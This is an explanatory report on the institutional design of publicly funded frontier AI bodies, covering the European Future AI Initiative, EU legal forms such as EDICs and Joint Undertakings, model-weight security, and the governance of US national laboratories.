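# The institutional design of publicly funded frontier AI research bodies: leadership, decision-making and security

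## What a public frontier AI body is and what it has to do

A public frontier AI body is an organisation that governments pay for, wholly or largely, to build, study or test the most capable AI systems. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all such systems. Governments set up their own bodies to learn what these systems can do, and some also want to build them without depending on a foreign supplier. The newest case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that seven EU states and the European Commission launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to the French president's office (*Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). The founders of any such body have to settle who leads it, who chooses its research and how it protects its most valuable files from theft. The right answers depend a good deal on whether the body's job is to build, study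 or test AI systems.

### Models, weights and compute

"Frontier AI" means AI at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the standard rises as AI improves. By 2026 it included original mathematics. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, called OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a wake-up call for scientists. A public body that would have been at the frontier when it was founded may be well behind it by the time its first staff arrive.

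A frontier model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The network multiplies its input by stored numbers called model weights, adds up the results, passes them on and repeats. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can translate, write software or prove theorems without a programmer having written instructions for those tasks.

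Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Public bodies often measure it in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. EFAI's member states plan to give it access to 100 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

A trained model's weights are what the laboratory makes and what it most needs to guard. Producing them takes months and a great many chips, but they are easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The developer cannot get a copy back, and whoever has it can run the model without the developer, on far fewer chips than training took, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

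Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"* that keeping model weights secure is the same as keeping them secret, because weights are just a list of numbers. But a laboratory can keep its weights secret and still be open about its staff, rules and reasoning, and Brundage thinks it should be.

### Building, testing and funding

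Building frontier models is by far the most expensive job that governments have considered giving to a public AI body. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a competitive European laboratory would cost €35 billion over three years. EFAI is starting with a little more than €1 billion. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the same think tank argued that such a laboratory could recover some of its costs by commercialising its applied research. It could also train large multimodal models like those already on the market, as long as trustworthy AI remained the overarching goal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries outside the two leading powers, could produce frontier models and is essential to their sovereignty.

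A builder needs engineers who have kept a training run going across thousands of chips, and the companies are competing for the same people. It also needs a lot of secrecy. The weights must stay inside until someone with the authority decides to release them, and Brundage thinks the methods may need protection too. He suggests testing a system in which each team knows only part of the laboratory's technical discoveries, so that one leaker or defector cannot take them all. He concedes that this may damage the working culture, and that it may go too far if it stops outsiders from trusting the project. Secure buildings are another problem, because according to Brundage no existing AI data centre is both large and secure.

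A builder can spend less by betting on methods that need less compute. EFAI's founders describe its work as going beyond large language models, into research too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for university laboratories. The bet is reasonable for a body that cannot raise €35 billion, but if it fails, the laboratory will not have the money to reach the frontier with the usual compute-intensive methods.

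Testing and studying other people's models costs much less, but it makes the public body dependent on the companies. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, says an international safety-research body would need its own computing facilities, staff terms that can compete with industry, and privileged access to the companies' best models, the data behind them and other material on their design. This access is the hardest to secure. Leading companies have voluntarily promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts how much these promises are worth without regulation. A testing body will rarely own the most capable system, so it learns about new developments late, which makes it a less attractive place to work. Some researchers also worry that moving safety specialists into a public institution takes them away from the companies where they could watch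 the risks arise.

Secrecy also works differently for a testing body, because it is guarding somebody else's property. Some evaluations may require the ability to copy a company's model, and each copy could be stolen. Chatham House notes that the problem may be smaller for research into the inner workings of models, which can often use older ones. A testing body could therefore have a small, heavily protected group work on the newest models while everyone else works under ordinary laboratory conditions.

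Funding outside research is the least demanding role for a public AI body. The body needs money or GPU hours to hand out, and programme staff who can tell whether a proposal is good or merely fashionable. It holds no model weights, and most of the researchers it pays expect to publish. The clearest recent example is in the UK, where the national research funder, UKRI, announced two university laboratories in June 2026 that will share up to £60 million from its engineering and physical sciences council. The SOFAIR Lab, under David Barber at University College London, is to develop open-source models that run on widely available hardware. The BOLD Lab, under Jakob Foerster at Oxford, is looking for ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing power because, Foerster said, the UK cannot win by trying to outspend the largest technology companies.

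UKRI first planned to fund one laboratory with £40 million. It instead funded two, giving each about £8 million at first and making the rest conditional on an assessment in autumn 2026. £2 million of each laboratory's money is for at least ten doctoral students. Paying in stages limits the funder's loss if it withdraws, but an assessment a few months after the launch can judge little beyond plans and recruitment, because it will be too early to know whether a new way of learning works.

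One body can do more than one of these jobs. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the European Commission's scheme for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations wanted it to combine in-house teams working on general-purpose models with networks of researchers elsewhere in Europe. That would concentrate effort while drawing on a broad base of talent. It would also put staff who need a locked building under the same management as researchers who need to collaborate openly, and the rules for one group would tend to spread to the other.

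### What "CERN for AI" refers to

Much of the public debate about these bodies uses the name "CERN for AI". CERN, founded in 1954, is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European states jointly pay for machines that none of them could afford alone, above all the Large Hadron Collider. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the label and found that it referred to quite different things. It variously meant a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, an effort to keep Europe competitive in compute, or a joint project to build frontier models.

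The individual proposals confirm the catalogue. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has used the phrase "CERN for AI" since 2018, and its *CERN for AI* proposes publicly owned and operated infrastructure with research attached. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, used the same phrase for a single facility that would take over frontier training runs from everyone else, alongside a monitoring agency with power over chip imports. The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, one of several rival schemes that CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists. In EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), Europe's intergovernmental research organisations, which are the same kind of body as CERN, offered their expertise and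 governance models as the foundation.

The phrase reached high politics in February 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in Paris that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* connects the remark with her plans for very large computing sites, called AI "gigafactories". A computing site does none of the three jobs by itself. Critics writing in Science|Business accused the Commission of playing with words. Others had objected to the label from the start, according to the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *How to lobby for large international science projects*. They argued that AI research does not need its computing power in one place, and that the political conditions that made CERN possible in the early 1950s no longer exist.

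Brundage's definition is among the more careful ones. In his version a "CERN for AI" pools the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, to make AI "securely, safely, and in the global interest", and in time it becomes the leading developer. He then lists what the definition leaves open:

- the project's goals, and which countries belong;
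- what would induce companies and governments to join;
- whether it is a government agency or a non-profit that governments pay;
- who takes the large and small decisions;
- whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies, and whether it replaces them or works beside them;
- the order of the steps, and who may sell the results.

That is nearly everything a founder would have to decide, and Brundage himself was unsure whether to keep using the term. The comparison with CERN also misleads on security. CERN could be open about almost everything at little risk because nobody could steal the Large Hadron Collider. A laboratory that trains frontier models cannot simply be as open, because its models can be copied onto a portable drive.

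### The bodies that exist

As of December 2026 governments have given all three jobs to somebody, though on very different scales.

| Body | Job | Who pays | Form and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Building, on open-science lines | Private partners; seven EU states, mainly in compute; European Commission support | Over €1 billion to start; 100 million GPU hours a year planned |
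| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and studying models | UK government | Institute inside the science ministry |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models, work on standards | US government | Centre inside the federal standards agency, NIST |
| RAISE | Funding and equipping AI research in science | European Commission | Began as a pilot in 2025 |
| SOFAIR Lab, University College London | Outside research: open-source models | UKRI | About £8 million at first, from a shared total of up to £60 million |
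| BOLD Lab, Oxford | Outside research: new ways of learning | UKRI | About £8 million at first, from the same total |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Building an open language model | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | Largest model of 2025: 70 billion weights |

EFAI has not opened yet. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. EFAI's private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, so whether it is "largely" public depends on how one values the states' compute.

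Of the seven, only Apertus has already trained and released a large general model. The model was never at the frontier, but its weights are public, so others can build on it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions a partnership with AI Singapore to adapt the Swiss-made model for Southeast Asia. None of the seven has yet built a model that matches the leading companies' best.

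### Four demands that conflict

Founders of public frontier AI bodies tend to want speed, scientific quality, democratic accountability and security all at once. In its report, the Centre for Future Generations wants leaders who can be effective immediately and governance that is both "agile and democratic". Each of the four demands is reasonable, but each makes at least one of the others harder to meet.

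Speed and accountability are the first requirements to conflict, because states are slow to agree. According to Seifert's history of CERN's beginnings, *All sounds good except when you look*, almost four and a half years passed between the first public proposal in December 1949 and full ratification by the twelve founding states. That delay was acceptable in physics, but several generations of AI models would come and go in the same time. Construction need not add as much delay as it did at CERN because, as Chatham House points out, chips and servers are modular and a data centre can grow in stages. The treaty is likely to be the slow part. Limiting it to a small group of willing states is one way to speed it up, but the body would then answer to fewer people.

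Security lowers scientific quality, partly by keeping some researchers out. Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who according to Seifert did most of the work to create CERN, turned down a Chicago professorship in 1946 because the secrecy around Enrico Fermi's research there shocked him. Vetting and sealed-off teams will lose a public AI laboratory some researchers who object to secrecy as he did. Brundage adds that a very secretive project gets too little outside criticism to find the flaws in its defences, and that rivals may read it as an attempt to race ahead. He would still put security in place before any push for capability, because a laboratory that advances capabilities on weak defences will probably see them stolen. This order makes the project slower early on but safer later, and it suits a project with a comfortable lead much better than one trying to catch up.

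Accountability and security conflict over who may know what. Parliaments and member states cannot oversee work that they are not allowed to see. The best attackers available to test a laboratory's defences work in intelligence services (Brundage mentions the US National Security Agency), but bringing them in may give them influence over the laboratory, or appear to. Brundage proposes making the decisions visible while keeping the weights secret. Nobody should be able to take a model out of the building without a conspicuous series of decisions involving many people, and staff who catch their leaders in a false statement should have a safe way to report it. The proposal is attractive, but it assumes that staff will speak up, and statutes alone do not ensure that.

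Governments have faced this combination of demands before, in their national laboratories. A national laboratory is a permanent, state-funded research site with its own staff and large equipment, such as Los Alamos in New Mexico, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. The state sets the mission but may contract a university or company to run the laboratory day to day.

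## Legal form and distance from government

The legal form of a public AI body determines who employs its researchers and who owns its chips and model weights. It also determines which rules on pay, purchasing and disclosure apply, who can give the director orders, and who can close the body.

A body that must use civil-service pay scales will struggle to hire, because those scales reward rank and years of service while AI companies pay for scarce skills. Public purchasing rules require a buyer to advertise a large contract, wait for bids and defend its choice against the losing bidders, and newer chips may be on sale by the time this is done. Disclosure laws let rivals as well as journalists request documents. A body without its own legal personality cannot own anything, so the weights it trains belong to the state, and a minister could pass them to the army or an intelligence service without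 the director's agreement.

A body further from government can usually hire and buy faster, but it is harder for an elected government to correct if it goes wrong.

### Ministry units, statutory bodies and treaty organisations

A unit inside a ministry is the quickest form to set up, because it needs no new law. Its staff are civil servants, its contracts are the ministry's, and the ministry's disclosure duties cover its documents, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. It usually needs the finance ministry's permission to pay an engineer well above the normal grade. The UK AI Security Institute has this form, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of a federal agency, is close to it.

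If ministers can set up a body quickly, they can also change it quickly. The British and American bodies both started as "AI safety institutes". In February 2025 the British technology secretary renamed the UK institute and narrowed its work towards security, and the US commerce secretary renamed the American one that June. Neither change needed a vote in the legislature. Closeness to government does help a testing body, since a government institute can hold classified information and warn ministers directly. But ministers' power to make quick changes would be a much bigger problem for a laboratory with a ten-year research plan.

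A body created by its own statute has legal personality, so it can employ people, sign contracts and own model weights. The legislature can also write exceptions into the statute. The act that created ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, exempts it from freedom-of-information law and stops ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. Passing such a statute takes parliamentary time and gives an opposition that dislikes the exceptions a chance to remove them. A later parliament can repeal the statute, but it has to do so in public.

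Treaty organisations, for which CERN is the usual model, are the furthest from any one government. Such an organisation sets its own pay scale and purchasing rules, owns what it builds, and takes orders only from its member states acting together, so no single minister can close it. It normally has immunity from national courts, and the host country's police normally need its consent to enter the premises. These protections help prevent the host from seizing its work, but they also complicate an investigation into an employee suspected of stealing model weights, unless the founders agree in advance on who investigates. Every founding parliament has to ratify the treaty, and later changes may need the same approvals.

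### Companies with state backing

A government can instead set up a non-profit company or foundation, or fund an existing one. The company is an ordinary employer, can own intellectual property and can be running within weeks. On paper its board is in charge, so it looks independent of government.

In practice, public funding often subjects the recipient to ministry rules. German federal grants, for example, normally forbid the recipient to pay its staff better than comparable federal employees. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, has been a company owned by the federal government since 2019, but it needed an act of parliament in 2023 to gain more freedom to award funding and use its budget without asking ministries first. Registering as a company does not by itself exempt such a body from purchasing and disclosure law, because whether those rules apply depends on how far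 the state finances or controls it.

Funders can also steer a company they do not own. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity. In July 2025 the technology secretary wrote to its chair asking it to put defence and national security first, and linked its future funding to the change. Its chief executive announced her departure two months later. The minister had no power to give the institute orders, but his influence over its funding was enough. I expect any laboratory with a single large public funder can be steered in the same way, whatever its articles of association provide.

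The usual American arrangement is the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, in which the government owns the site and equipment and a contracted company or university employs the staff.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed a much larger partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). The United States and its allies would work with companies to carry out frontier training runs in a single project. This is the last of four institutions in his plan. The first is national regulation that applies above a compute threshold. The second is an international agency that would check the national regimes, and the third is an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without a certified regime. The plan relies on access to chips to give states a reason to join and stay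 in.

Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one led by a large technology company or a single state. The legitimacy argument is strong if the allies have real votes, but weaker if they contribute money and sites while Washington controls the chips and American companies keep the staff and know-how. European leaders now worry about that kind of dependence. At the Paris summit where EFAI was launched, Ursula von der Leyen complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). An allied partnership would need a founding agreement that prevents its largest member from cutting off the others. A company statute cannot do that, and a treaty would bring back the delay.

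### Joint Undertakings and EDICs

EU law provides two legal forms between the national company and the treaty organisation. Both let a group of states and private partners jointly own a body without a new treaty.

The EU creates Joint Undertakings under Article 187 of its founding treaty, which lets it set up bodies to carry out its research programmes. The Commission proposes a regulation, and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopts it after consulting the European Parliament and the Economic and Social Committee. The Council needs only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The members are the Union, participating states and private members, and the EU budget usually pays a large part of the costs. In return, EU staff rules determine pay, EU financial rules govern spending, and EU law gives the public a right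 to request documents.

The most relevant example is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers for Europe. The Commission proposed it in January 2018 and the Council adopted the regulation that September, which is fast for EU law. The Commission ran it until September 2020, when it became able to manage its own budget. EuroHPC owns or co-owns its machines, while institutions in the host countries operate them. It also funds research. In February 2026 it and the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). Because the winner trains the model, the Joint Undertaking does not need to employ several hundred model builders on EU staff grades.

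The European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, is newer. Decision (EU) 2022/2481, the EU's programme for digital policy up to 2030, created the form for projects that several countries want to run together. At least three member states must take part. They get approval as follows:

1. The states apply to the Commission with draft statutes and a technical description of the project. The host state also declares whether it recognises the consortium as an international body, which can exempt its purchases from value-added tax.
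2. The Commission assesses the application against the programme's aims and the practical arrangements.
3. A committee of national officials gives its opinion. A qualified majority against the plan blocks it, but if there is no such majority either way, the Commission can usually go ahead.
4. The Commission adopts a decision setting up the EDIC, which becomes a legal person when that decision enters into force.

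A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) can own property and patents, sign contracts and go to court in every member state. Its highest body is an assembly of members, which adopts the budget and appoints a director. Private companies, public institutions, countries outside the EU and international organisations may join if the statutes allow. The member states together must hold the majority of the votes, regardless of how many others join or how much they pay. The Commission attends without a vote and can veto only activities paid for by the EU programmes that it manages centrally.

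Two other rules matter for a laboratory that must keep secrets. Other member states may join later on fair and reasonable terms, so the founders cannot simply limit membership to a small group of governments they trust. EU law, the statutes and the law of the country where the EDIC has its seat all govern how it works, so the choice of seat affects employment law, disclosure and how the authorities can vet staff.

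The first EDICs date from February 2024, about a year after the form became available. One of them, the Alliance for Language Technologies, supports European language data and models. A later EDIC, which the Commission set up in autumn 2025 for "digital commons" such as open-source software, had its own panel at a digital sovereignty summit in Berlin that November. *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* (Blankertz, 2025) reports that the organisers withdrew a digital commons representative's invitation to that panel a week beforehand. The law guarantees states a majority in an EDIC but does not guarantee anyone else a say.

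| Form | Employer and pay | Owner of weights and equipment | Purchasing and disclosure | Who gives orders, who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | The state, on civil-service terms | The state | The ministry's rules | The minister, for both |
| Statutory body | The body, as its statute allows | The body | Public rules, unless the statute makes exceptions | Its board; the legislature can close it |
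| Treaty organisation | The organisation, on its own scale | The organisation | Its own rules | Member states acting together, for both |
| Joint Undertaking | The undertaking, under EU staff rules | The undertaking, sometimes with hosts | EU financial and document-access rules | Its governing board; the Council can end it, or it expires |
| EDIC | The consortium, under local law and its statutes | The consortium | EU law, local law and its statutes | Its assembly; members can wind it up |
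| Non-profit company | The company, subject to grant conditions | The company | Depends on state funding and control | Its board; owners can close it, and funders can starve it |

### How EFAI came about

EFAI appears to have begun as a Franco-German plan under a slightly different name. France and Germany hosted the Berlin summit on 18 November 2025, where Blankertz reported that they announced an environment for developing frontier AI with public and private partners. Delegations from nearly all EU member states attended. In the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), the hosts told the other governments that frontier AI was among the summit's commitments.

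The plan was soon named the European Frontier AI Initiative. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026 and a founding task force to prepare it. On 13 January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that an internal document listed 30 leading researchers as supporters and that the launch was due in late March.

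In *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the European Commission gave European AI developers until 12 March to apply for a forum that would map existing work, look for bottlenecks and help shape the initiative. Consulting experts was sensible, but doing so less than three weeks before the laboratory's planned launch suggests that the founders had settled little about its shape. The laboratory launched on 2 December, about eight months late.

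No official statement seems to say that the "Frontier" initiative became the "Future" one, but there is good evidence that they are the same project. France, Germany and the Commission back both, both are non-profit laboratories with public and private money, and their initials match. Their research plans are also similar. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists early priorities that include agentic AI (which carries out tasks in many steps), reinforcement learning (which trains a system by rewarding success), physical AI (which controls robots and other machines) and world models (which predict how a situation will change). These are close to the work "beyond large language models" that EFAI's founders describe.

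Between the two announcements, the number of sponsoring states grew from two to seven: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Widening the group may explain some of the delay, though I have seen no account of the negotiations. Telecompaper expects the opening in the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the Berlin summit.

If CFG is right that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, the eight-month delay more than doubled that cost. CFG also cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models. EFAI will open that year with about a billion euros to cover all its costs.

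### What the founders are contributing

The first phase will provide more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée. The private partners behind the €800 million pledge include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD.

It is unclear from the announcement whether the €800 million is part of the billion or additional to it. The first seems more likely to me, because the announcement gives the total before naming the contributors. If so, private partners supply most of the cash and a little over €200 million has to come from elsewhere. Otherwise, EFAI has at least €1.8 billion, and more than half of it could be public. The difference affects any judgment of how much influence the companies have bought.

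The states mainly contribute compute, at 100 million GPU hours a year, or 500 million over the planned five years. That is worth more than the companies' €800 million if an hour is worth more than €1.60. Commercial providers have generally charged more than that for recent high-end chips, so EFAI may be a mostly public body even though most of its money is private. Hours on older machines would be worth less, which would change the calculation.

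Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. EFAI could do about three such runs a year if it did nothing else and could use its hours in large blocks. Getting large blocks could be difficult, because training a large model works best on thousands of closely connected chips for weeks at a time, and the hours will come from public computing centres that have other users. If seven states each offered a modest share of their own machines, they would reach the promised total, but EFAI would still not have one place to train a very large model.

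### Why an EDIC and not a Joint Undertaking

In its 2025 blueprint for a European "CERN for AI", the think tank CFG took the other route and, after commissioning legal advice, chose a Joint Undertaking. The choice makes sense for the laboratory it proposed. A few willing governments and a retailer could not provide €35 billion in three years, so some of the money would have to come from the EU budget, and in a Joint Undertaking the Union shares the costs and sits on the governing board. Industry can also take part, as can non-EU countries that have joined the EU's research programme. Because a Joint Undertaking is set up by Council regulation, it would also be hard for one disappointed government to dismantle the project.

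EFAI is a much smaller project, which weakens the case for a Joint Undertaking. The seven founders have about 60 per cent of the EU's population, but they would have needed the votes of at least eight more states to get a Council regulation, and some of those states would have wanted a site, a share of the contracts or a different mission. An EDIC needs only three states, and the others can stop it only by organising a majority against it. The founders had already missed one launch date, so they had good reason to prefer an EDIC.

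Pay also favours an EDIC. The founders' original announcement promised competitive salaries, and CFG agreed that these were a key element. EU staff grades make it hard to offer a senior AI engineer a competitive salary. An EDIC can in principle pay whatever its members approve, subject to employment law in the country where it has its seat. I think this alone is a strong argument for the EDIC if the body's main task is to build. A body that mainly funds outside projects or buys supercomputers loses much less by accepting EU pay.

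CFG itself seems to have accepted a structure other than its first choice. Late in 2025 it called the initiative's public-private, non-profit form fitting, because a laboratory without shareholders could take on research with a high risk of failure and resist the pressure to "release or perish". It also praised the plan to hand promising projects to private investors once they were ready. But it wanted the laboratory to do security-sensitive and dual-use (civilian and military) research, and it suggested Canadian, Swiss and British partners. An EDIC can admit those countries if its statutes allow, though only as part of the minority. The security-sensitive work is harder to accommodate, because EFAI's founders have committed the project to open science.

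Open science also complicates the handover to investors. The founders want EFAI to produce a new generation of European start-ups, but anything the laboratory publishes is as useful to a company in California as to one in Helsinki. For an advantage, European start-ups would have to rely on knowing the work better than their competitors or on rights that the laboratory kept back. EFAI's statutes or its contracts with partners need to set out who owns inventions, such as one made by an EFAI employee on a French supercomputer with a German company's money. CFG warned about such ownership disputes in 2025.

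Under the EDIC rules, the states must together have more votes than the companies, even if the companies supply four-fifths of the cash. That protects the public purpose on paper. The companies can still protect themselves by, for example, paying in yearly instalments or asking for statutes that require a larger majority on the budget. AMD has a further interest because it sells the kind of equipment the laboratory will use. A partner that helps decide what the laboratory buys should not also bid to supply it. Blankertz's criticism of the Berlin plans also applies here. She argued that the large technology companies already work to steer the AI research agenda, and that trying to catch up with them would entrench them further.

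The founders have also described EFAI as both an EDIC in the making and a non-profit laboratory, which could mean two things. The EDIC could itself be the laboratory, employing the researchers and owning the weights. Or it could provide the states' compute and money while a separate non-profit company did the research. In the second case, the states' guaranteed majority would apply to the EDIC but not automatically to the company, so the private partners could have much more say over the research than the EDIC rules suggest.

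The statutes should settle EFAI's seat and voting rights, but none were in force when the founders launched it, because the Commission had not yet set up the EDIC. According to the Élysée, the Commission has promised to speed up the approval. Until the Commission approves the EDIC, neither the seat nor the voting rights are legally fixed, and EFAI has no assembly that could appoint an EDIC director. It does have an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Such a committee can help recruit scientists and improve the research plan, but under the EDIC rules the assembly and the director make the decisions.

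The EDIC rules do not cover the protection of model weights, because their drafters had shared digital infrastructure in mind. If the founders want vetted staff, a sealed-off building or limits on which partners can see unreleased models, they will have to add those rules themselves. They would do well to agree on them before the laboratory opens, since any of the other 20 member states may ask to join, and a newcomer will find it easier to accept a security rule that already applies to everyone than one that seems to target it.

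## How national laboratories are run

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories and hires outside organisations to run 16 of them. This government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a legal basis. The laboratories now work on particle physics, wind turbines and nuclear waste as well as weapons. Since late 2025 they have also been central to the US government's programme to use AI in science.

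Congress has had doubts about the system for decades. In 2014 it ordered the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (CRENEL) to conduct another review. The commissioners, Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), visited all 17 laboratories and counted more than 50 earlier studies of them. In the 2014 budget year the laboratories had over 55,000 staff and a total budget of $14.3 billion, including $11.7 billion from the Department of Energy.

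### Who does what

The government decides what a laboratory should work on, and the contractor decides how to do it. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The department owns the site and equipment, sets up research programmes and pays for them.
2. It chooses an operator, which can be a university, a non-profit, an industrial firm or a partnership. Stanford University, for example, runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California. The operator employs the staff, so they are not civil servants.
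3. Federal officials in a site office at the laboratory manage the contract and check the operator's work.
4. Each year the department scores the laboratory. A good score raises the operator's fee and can earn it extra years on the contract.
5. When the contract runs out, the department either extends it or invites other organisations to bid.

The scoring is most developed at the ten laboratories under the department's Office of Science, which introduced its current system in 2006. Each laboratory has eight performance goals, and at the start of the year officials write down the results they most want. At the end of the year, every organisation that spent more than $1 million at the laboratory rates the laboratory's science, and the office gives more weight to those that spent more. The site office rates the management. Officials then compare the proposed scores across all ten laboratories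 to keep them consistent, and the office publishes the grades.

The fees are small compared with the budgets. Glauthier and colleagues calculated that the average operator could earn 1.76 per cent of what the department paid its laboratory, while the operator of Los Alamos could earn 3.17 per cent, or $63.4 million. The commissioners wanted fixed fees because they thought that competing for the fee had led laboratories to focus on meeting formal requirements. NASA had already made this change at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where staff reported less bureaucracy. The laboratory still had a reason to perform well, because good work brought it more research money from NASA.

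The department can also replace the contractor, a bigger threat that it has carried out at Los Alamos. The University of California ran the laboratory alone from 1943 until 2006, when a company it had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and others took over. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store. The department later declined to extend the company's contract, and a new partnership, which also includes the university, replaced it in 2018. Most of the staff kept their jobs through both changes. Reopening a contract lets the government replace the top managers without losing the scientists, but bad habits among the staff below them are likely to survive.

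### What the government gains

The operator employs the staff, so it does not have to use civil-service pay grades. In 2014 the maximum ordinary federal salary was $157,100, while a contractor could charge the government up to $487,000 for one employee's pay. The operator can pay more out of its fee, and the commissioners listed salary gaps among the costs a fee has to cover.

Of the 17 laboratories, only the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works on fossil fuels, is staffed by federal employees. Glauthier and colleagues found its research less consistent than that of the best laboratories and suggested that the department consider handing the research to a contractor. They believed that contractor-run laboratories recruit better and have closer ties with universities. This is fairly weak evidence for the contractor model, because a contractor with the same duties might have done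 no better. About 90 per cent of the laboratory's money goes to work done elsewhere or to managing programmes, which leaves its director less time for research.

A permanent site also lets the government build machines that no university could afford and keep them running for decades. The Advanced Light Source at Berkeley, which produces very bright X-rays, opened in 1993. More than 30,000 scientists from universities and industry use the department's large machines each year, and researchers request up to three times the available time on some of them.

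Laboratory directors can spend some money on their own priorities. In 2015 a laboratory could put up to 6 per cent of its budget into projects that its researchers proposed. At Berkeley, $484,000 spent on these projects helped to win a $250 million federal bioenergy institute and a $500 million contract from BP. The commissioners chose this example because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of the average return. At the weapons laboratories, the money also supports more than half of the postdoctoral researchers. New recruits need unclassified work while they wait for a security clearance, which can take a year or longer.

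### Layers of approval

Under the contract as originally conceived, officials set the direction and otherwise leave the laboratory alone. Glauthier and colleagues found that this arrangement had broken down at many laboratories, and that both sides were to blame. Some laboratories had hidden problems from the department and dealt with Congress without its knowledge. Officials had responded with more rules and milestones, which gave the laboratories more reason to be secretive.

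Six groups helped manage each laboratory, including the director's own team, the site office and several offices in Washington. The commissioners heard a saying that almost anyone in the chain could refuse a request but only the person at the top could approve it. Each reviewer tended to add a margin of safety, so the result was more cautious than any of them would have chosen alone. At the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, the site office made more than 1,000 walk-through inspections a year in addition to its formal assessments. When the government tightened its travel rules in 2012, getting permission to attend a conference took so long that many scientists stopped submitting papers.

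The department also divided the money into very small amounts. The 2014 appropriation for nuclear weapons work reached the laboratories and other sites in 1,278 separate pots. Managers needed approval from Congress to move more than $5 million or 10 per cent of a budget line, whichever was lower, and getting it took three to six months.

Overhead was another large cost. For every $100 they spent directly on research, the three weapons laboratories spent $85 on overhead. The other laboratories spent $58, about the same as leading American universities. The commissioners attributed the difference to nuclear and classified work. An AI laboratory would not handle nuclear material, so its overhead should be lower than the weapons laboratories', but guards, vetting and sealed buildings would still make it higher than a university's.

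Some of this bureaucracy was avoidable. Laboratories that gave officials direct access to their performance data needed fewer inspections, and some site offices had halved their staff as a result. The commissioners proposed that each laboratory agree a plan of fewer than ten pages with the department every year and then have more freedom to carry it out. Only laboratories that abused this freedom would face closer supervision. This arrangement is sensible, but it depends on officials not responding to a scandal at one laboratory by tightening the rules for all of them, as they had often done before.

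### The 1999 security reform

The worst of those scandals began in March 1999, when *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen American nuclear weapon designs from Los Alamos. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist there, and the laboratory dismissed him. Prosecutors never charged him with spying for China. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. But Lee had copied nuclear weapons files onto portable tapes, and the laboratory had not noticed for years.

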